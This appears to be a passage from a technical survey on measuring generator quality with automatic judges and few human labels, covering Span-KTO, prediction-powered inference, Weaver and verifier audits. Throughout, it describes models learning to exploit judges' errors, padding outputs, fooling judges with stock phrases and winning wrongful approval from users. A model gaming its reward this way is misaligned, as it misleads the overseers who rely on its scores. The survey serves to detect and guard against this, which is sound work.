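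A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each reply in 125,528 conversations as positive, neutral or negative, and had to quote the words that supported its label. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. People usually moved on to the next task when the assistant did well, and complained when it didn't. Of the complaints with a stated category, more than half were about errors in carrying out the task and about a fifth about misunderstandings.

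The team chose not to train a scorer on this data, because it expected a stronger model to exploit the scorer's errors. It used the labels directly. For each labelled stretch of the assistant's work, let

r = log(probability under the current weights / probability under the original weights)

The method, called Span-KTO, raises σ(β(r − z)) for work that users approved and σ(−β(r − z)) for work they rejected. σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, z is a running average of r, and β is 0.01. This makes the model more likely to repeat approved work and less likely to repeat rejected work. β is small because r adds up over every token. If each token in a 1,000-token reply becomes about 11% more likely, r is 100. With z at zero, β(r − z) is then 1, and σ(1) is 0.73.

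The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, which imitates good and bad work alike. Span-KTO raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. Simply leaving out the rejected work gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because unsuccessful attempts still contain a lot of sound code.

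These gains are useful, but test suites rather than people determined whether the tasks were solved, so the gains don't show whether the engineers were happier with the new model. The team also reports that 98.9% of the users' evaluations were reasonable, but that figure comes from the language model that labelled them. If an engineer's evaluation rests on a mistake that the model also makes, the model will label the evaluation reasonable.

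User feedback also depends on what users notice. An engineer who sees an error message will report it, but one who receives code with a hidden security flaw will probably move on to the next request. Under the labelling rules, the model's reply would count as neutral, and the model would learn from the flawed code in the ordinary way.

People can even misjudge whether a tool helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), but they thought they were working faster (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026). The tools have changed a lot since then, and METR considers the data from its follow-up experiment unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

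### Can the same users be the final judges?

Human judges can settle questions of taste if they judge new outputs without knowing which model made them. The rise in FLUX.2-dev's Arena score is good evidence of this kind about Arena's users, but other audiences need their own comparison. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes a similar point about ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, too many for one default personality to suit everyone.

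Even then, it matters when we ask. A user's first reaction to a reply and their opinion a month later are both genuine preferences, and training on the first can lower the second. Developers who care about the later opinion have to ask users again later.

Users who supply the reward are poor final judges of correctness. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and people approve 70% of its right answers. If training raises their approval of wrong answers from 41% to 65%, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, overall approval rises from 56% to 68%. A developer who relied on approval would report a gain of 12 points, though the model was right no more often than before.

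Recruiting new users wouldn't solve this, because they would have the same three minutes and be misled by the same arguments. The final judges need something that the people who provided the reward lacked, such as more time, relevant expertise or a program they can run. This makes each judgment more expensive, so developers can usually afford it for only a small sample of outputs.

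## Combining many automatic scores with few human judgments

A small sample of careful human judgments gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of how good a generator is. An automatic judge can score far more outputs, but scoring more of them doesn't reduce a consistent error. If a judge's scores average 7 points too high, scoring 20,000 outputs gives a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, but the estimate is still 7 points too high. We can use the human sample to measure the judge's error and then correct the automatic average.

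### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average, such as the share of outputs that are good, the estimate is

estimate = mean automatic score on N outputs + mean of (human score − automatic score) on n other outputs

Suppose an automatic judge passes 57% of 20,000 images. People check another 400 and pass 50% of them, while the judge passes 56% of the same 400. The judge's pass rate on those 400 is 6 points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 57% gives a corrected estimate of 51%.

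The method makes no assumption about what kind of mistakes the judge makes, but it requires labels that were not used to build the judge. A team that used its 400 labels to improve the judge's instructions would therefore need new labels.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree:

variance = variance of (human − automatic) / n + variance of automatic / N

Suppose that about half the outputs are good and the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, with equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The difference between the human and automatic scores is 0 for 85% of outputs, +1 for 7.5% and −1 for 7.5%, so its variance is 0.15. The variance of the human verdicts themselves is 0.25. With 400 labels and 20,000 automatic scores, we get

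human labels alone: 0.25/400 = 0.000625, a margin of ±4.9 points

corrected estimate: 0.15/400 + 0.25/20,000 = 0.0003875, a margin of ±3.9 points

Human labels alone would need 0.25/0.0003875, or about 645 labels, to be this precise.

An unreliable judge can make the estimate worse than ignoring the judge altogether. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

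estimate = human mean on n + λ × (automatic mean on N − automatic mean on n)

If the judge's average score is lower on the 400 labelled outputs than on the other 20,000, the 400 are probably slightly worse than the outputs overall, and the estimate should be higher than the human average. A weight controls the size of this adjustment, with 1 giving the original method and 0 ignoring the judge. In the example, the best weight is 0.69, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 770 human labels alone. The next table shows how many human labels would match the precision of 400 labels combined with other judges, if half the outputs are good and the errors are balanced.

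| Judge agrees with people | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 328 labels | 474 labels |
| 85% | 645 labels | 770 labels |
| 95% | 1,818 labels | 1,943 labels |

Scoring more outputs would hardly help. Even with unlimited automatic scores from the 85% judge, the 400 labels would be worth only 784.

### When the labels come from an older generator

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random draws from the same population. They extend it to certain kinds of difference between the two populations, but a team can't simply label outputs from one version of a generator and apply the correction to a later version.

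Suppose the team measured the 85% accurate judge on an early version of the generator and found an average error of zero. The generator then learns during training to trigger the judge's errors. Half of its outputs are still good, but the judge now accepts 45% of the bad ones instead of 15%.

| | With the 400 old labels | With 400 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic average | 65% | 65% |
| Correction | 0 | −15 points |
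| Estimate | 65% ± 3.9 | 50% ± 5.2 |

The old labels give a confident answer that is 15 points too high, and the narrow margin gives the team no warning. The new labels give the right answer with a wider margin, because the judge has become less reliable. (The best weight would reduce it to ±4.5.)

An old correction can also make an estimate too low. In the earlier illustration of how GenEval drifts, the benchmark was about right for the older generator and 13 points too low for the newer one, although it still accepted 85% of correct images and 20% of incorrect ones. When those rates stay the same, we can use them to recover the true share of good outputs:

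true share = (automatic pass rate − share of bad outputs accepted) / J

For the newer generator this gives the correct answer, (0.8175 − 0.20)/0.65, or 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into a fuller statistical model and lets them vary between groups of outputs. But old rates don't correct for a generator that has learned to exploit the judge. In the table's example they would give an estimate of 71%, even further from the truth than 65%.

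### Why a weaker judge can save at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their result has four conditions:

- People and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The team picks the outputs for labelling uniformly at random.
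- The estimate is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts it gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.

The correlation ρ between human and automatic verdicts limits how much automatic scores can help. Automatic verdicts can explain only a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts, and human labels have to supply the rest. Even with unlimited automatic scores, each human label is therefore at most as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Under the four conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so automatic scores can at most double the effective number of human labels.

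Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are good and the judge makes 10 mistakes, so it is as accurate as the generator. The judge is most useful if all 10 mistakes are good outputs that it rejects. Every acceptance is then correct, but half of its 20 rejections are wrong, and its verdicts don't show which half. In this case ρ² is about 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 5 bad outputs and rejects 5 good ones, that figure falls to about 1.25. If all 10 mistakes are bad outputs that it accepts, the judge accepts everything and adds no information.

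The 85% judge in the earlier example does not meet the last condition, because it agrees with people 85% of the time while 50% of the generator's outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues also show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the limit on the gain from prediction-powered estimates is 2/ε. Here ε is 0.15/0.50, or 0.3, so the limit is about 6.7. The actual gain of 1.9 is below 2 only by coincidence, and the 95% judge in the first table made each label worth nearly 5.

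The savings shrink as the generator improves. If the judge still accepts 85% of good outputs and rejects 85% of bad ones, but 90% of outputs are now good, 400 labels are worth about 535 instead of 770. The limit of two now applies as well.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller gains in practice. The largest possible gain was less than a factor of two when GPT-4 compared chatbot answers. The same was true on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but not beyond two for the strongest models.

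Even if an automatic judge often agrees with people, it may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that passes 90% of them at random agrees with people 82% of the time. Its average pass rate is exactly right, but its scores give no information about whether any single output is good, so using them doesn't reduce the labels needed.

A team can do better than the limit when judging is much easier than generating, or when it has enough data to train a specialised judge. For example, counting the cups in a picture may be easier than drawing the right number of them. The limit also applies to cheap human judgments, such as those of hurried crowdworkers, when a team corrects them using a few careful ones.

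### Weighting several weak verifiers

A few labels can also help a team decide how much to trust each of several verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers to the same question. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much weight as the best. With plentiful labels, weighted combinations chose the right answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average. But fitting the weights with labels for only 1% of the data reduced accuracy by an average of 20.1%.

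Weaver needs few labels because it learns mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It converts every score into an acceptance or a rejection and drops verifiers that accept far too many or too few answers. It uses labels for 1% of the data, which may be only 5 to 10 questions, to help set the cut-offs and estimate how many answers are right. Weaver then estimates each verifier's accuracy, assuming that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is right.

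The idea is easiest to see when half the answers are right and each verifier makes both kinds of error equally often. If two verifiers have accuracies a and b, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left side of the formula is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. For A, (2a − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64, so if A is better than chance, it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of the three estimates requires anyone to label which answers are right.

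The table shows how often each method chose a right answer, averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Combining verifiers helps less when their errors are correlated, because verifiers that make the same mistakes add little information. The nine judges, for example, were worth only about two votes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns as they added up to 15 verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

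Shared mistakes also distort the weights. Suppose A and B have the same accuracies as before but share enough mistakes to agree on 84% of answers instead of 74%. The calculation now gives estimated accuracies of 98% for A, 86% for B and 67% for C. It counts some of the shared errors as accuracy and reduces the weight of C, the only verifier whose errors are independent of the others'.

These experiments tested Weaver only for choosing among answers from a fixed generator. In training, the generator would learn to produce answers that the combined verifiers accept, and mistakes shared by most of the verifiers would be the easiest to exploit. *Weaver* lists training as a direction for future work.

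### Auditing the verifier before training

A training team can use human labels at several points in a run, starting with an audit of the verifier. For one such audit, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations for 60 cases, ranging from faithful to padded or irrelevant. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two outputs, and whether its scores were too high or too low. They also did a short trial run to see how often the reward distinguished between outputs. Real training runs showed that the audit and trial run together had predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The researchers recommend a verifier that scores too low over one that scores too high, if a team has to choose.

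Zhang's audit of the MBPP tests also identified problems on which the tests were less reliable during training. The share of programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones was 43.8 percentage points higher on the problems the audit had flagged than on the others. Zhang describes the audit as measuring exposure, not final damage.

An audit should also include outputs that the untrained generator would rarely produce. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. A random sample of ordinary answers would probably miss this weakness, but training might push the generator toward such outputs. For images, the team could add pictures with known defects, such as an extra limb.

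A verifier's published accuracy is a poor substitute for such an audit. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of reward models that a model's accuracy on standard tests may not match its performance in selection or reinforcement learning.

### Keeping a judge out of the reward

Experiments also show that a held-out judge is useful during training. Arunkumar and colleagues scored every sampled explanation with both the flawed reward and the exact one, and saw the two diverge. The number of cited features was a simpler warning sign. Within the first third of training, it rose higher in the runs where the model learned to pad its explanations than in any other run, while the length of the text looked normal.

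Even with a held-out judge, a total score alone may not reveal the damage. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Citing nearly everything had raised its recall enough to offset the low precision. A team should therefore look at the parts of a score separately.

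The held-out judge is also the better source of automatic scores for the corrected estimate. The frozen Scale-RAE scorer's correlation with its outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. If a scorer's correlation with human verdicts fell by the same amount, each human label combined with its scores would go from being worth at most 2.4 labels without the scores to at most 1.03.

### Choosing which outputs people label

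When a model learns to exploit a verifier's errors, the resulting outputs get high scores, so people should check high-scoring outputs first. Outputs on which the verifiers disagree are also informative. In Weaver's tests on difficult science questions, the verifiers' collective choice was right 91% of the time when more than 20 agreed and 48% of the time when they were evenly split. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which outputs the verifiers disagreed on were mostly incorrect.

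The repair of Scale-RAE tested a similar idea in training, but it sent the most suspicious images to an outside panel of automatic scorers. Using people instead is a reasonable recommendation, but the evidence for it is only indirect.

Targeted labels also need weights if the team wants to estimate overall quality. Suppose the verifiers agree on 90% of outputs and people overturn 5% of those verdicts, while they overturn 50% of the verdicts on the other 10%. If the errors are balanced within each group, the most precise way to divide 400 labels is to spend about 296 on the outputs where the verifiers agree and 104 on those where they disagree. The correction is then

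0.9 × average difference where verifiers agree + 0.1 × average difference where they disagree

Outputs on which the verifiers disagree receive 26% of the 400 labels but make up only 10% of all outputs, so a plain average over the labels would give them too much weight. With each group weighted by its share of all outputs, the 400 labels are as useful as about 514 chosen at random, which is a moderate gain. Nearly three-quarters of the labels still go to outputs on which the verifiers agree, and only those labels can reveal mistakes that all the verifiers share.

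### Deciding when to stop or refresh

The team can have people judge new outputs at regular intervals and compare the results with the training score. Whether each measure is rising or falling is more informative than the gap between them. A gap alone is not enough reason to stop. Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier with an outdated policy did no clear harm, even though its score ended more than 0.3 below the true reward in both runs.

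| Training score | Human verdicts | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Improving | Continue |
| Rising | Flat or getting worse | Return to an earlier version and retrain the scorer on new labels |
| Stuck near its maximum | Flat | Use harder prompts or a stricter scorer |
| Flat or falling | Improving | Continue, but stop using the score to measure progress |

These responses are recommendations, and the closest tests in training used automatic checks, such as the vision-language model that looks for early distortions and drops the scorer responsible. Arunkumar and colleagues recorded the divergence between the two rewards but did not use it to stop a run.

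The number of labels determines how small a problem the team can notice. With 100 new labels, it would detect the 15-point error in the earlier example about 80% of the time, but a 5-point error only about 20% of the time. It would need roughly 620 labels to detect the 5-point error 80% of the time. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Ten independent checks at the usual 95% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the team should set a stricter threshold for each check or confirm any alarm with a second sample.

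### Reporting the result

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make studies of verifier errors comparable. In their own survey they recorded where each verifier's errors came from, which way they went and whether they were random or systematic, along with the training setup and the effect on training. The calculations above suggest some further details that a training team should report:

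- which version of the generator produced the labelled outputs, and how the team chose them
- how many outputs people labelled, with both the raw automatic average and the corrected estimate
- how often the verifier wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs from that version
- whether the held-out judge influenced any decision, such as when to stop, since a judge that helps to choose the final version tends to overrate it

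Zhang's report adds another useful practice. It labels every claim as confirmatory or exploratory, so readers can tell which analyses Zhang had preregistered.
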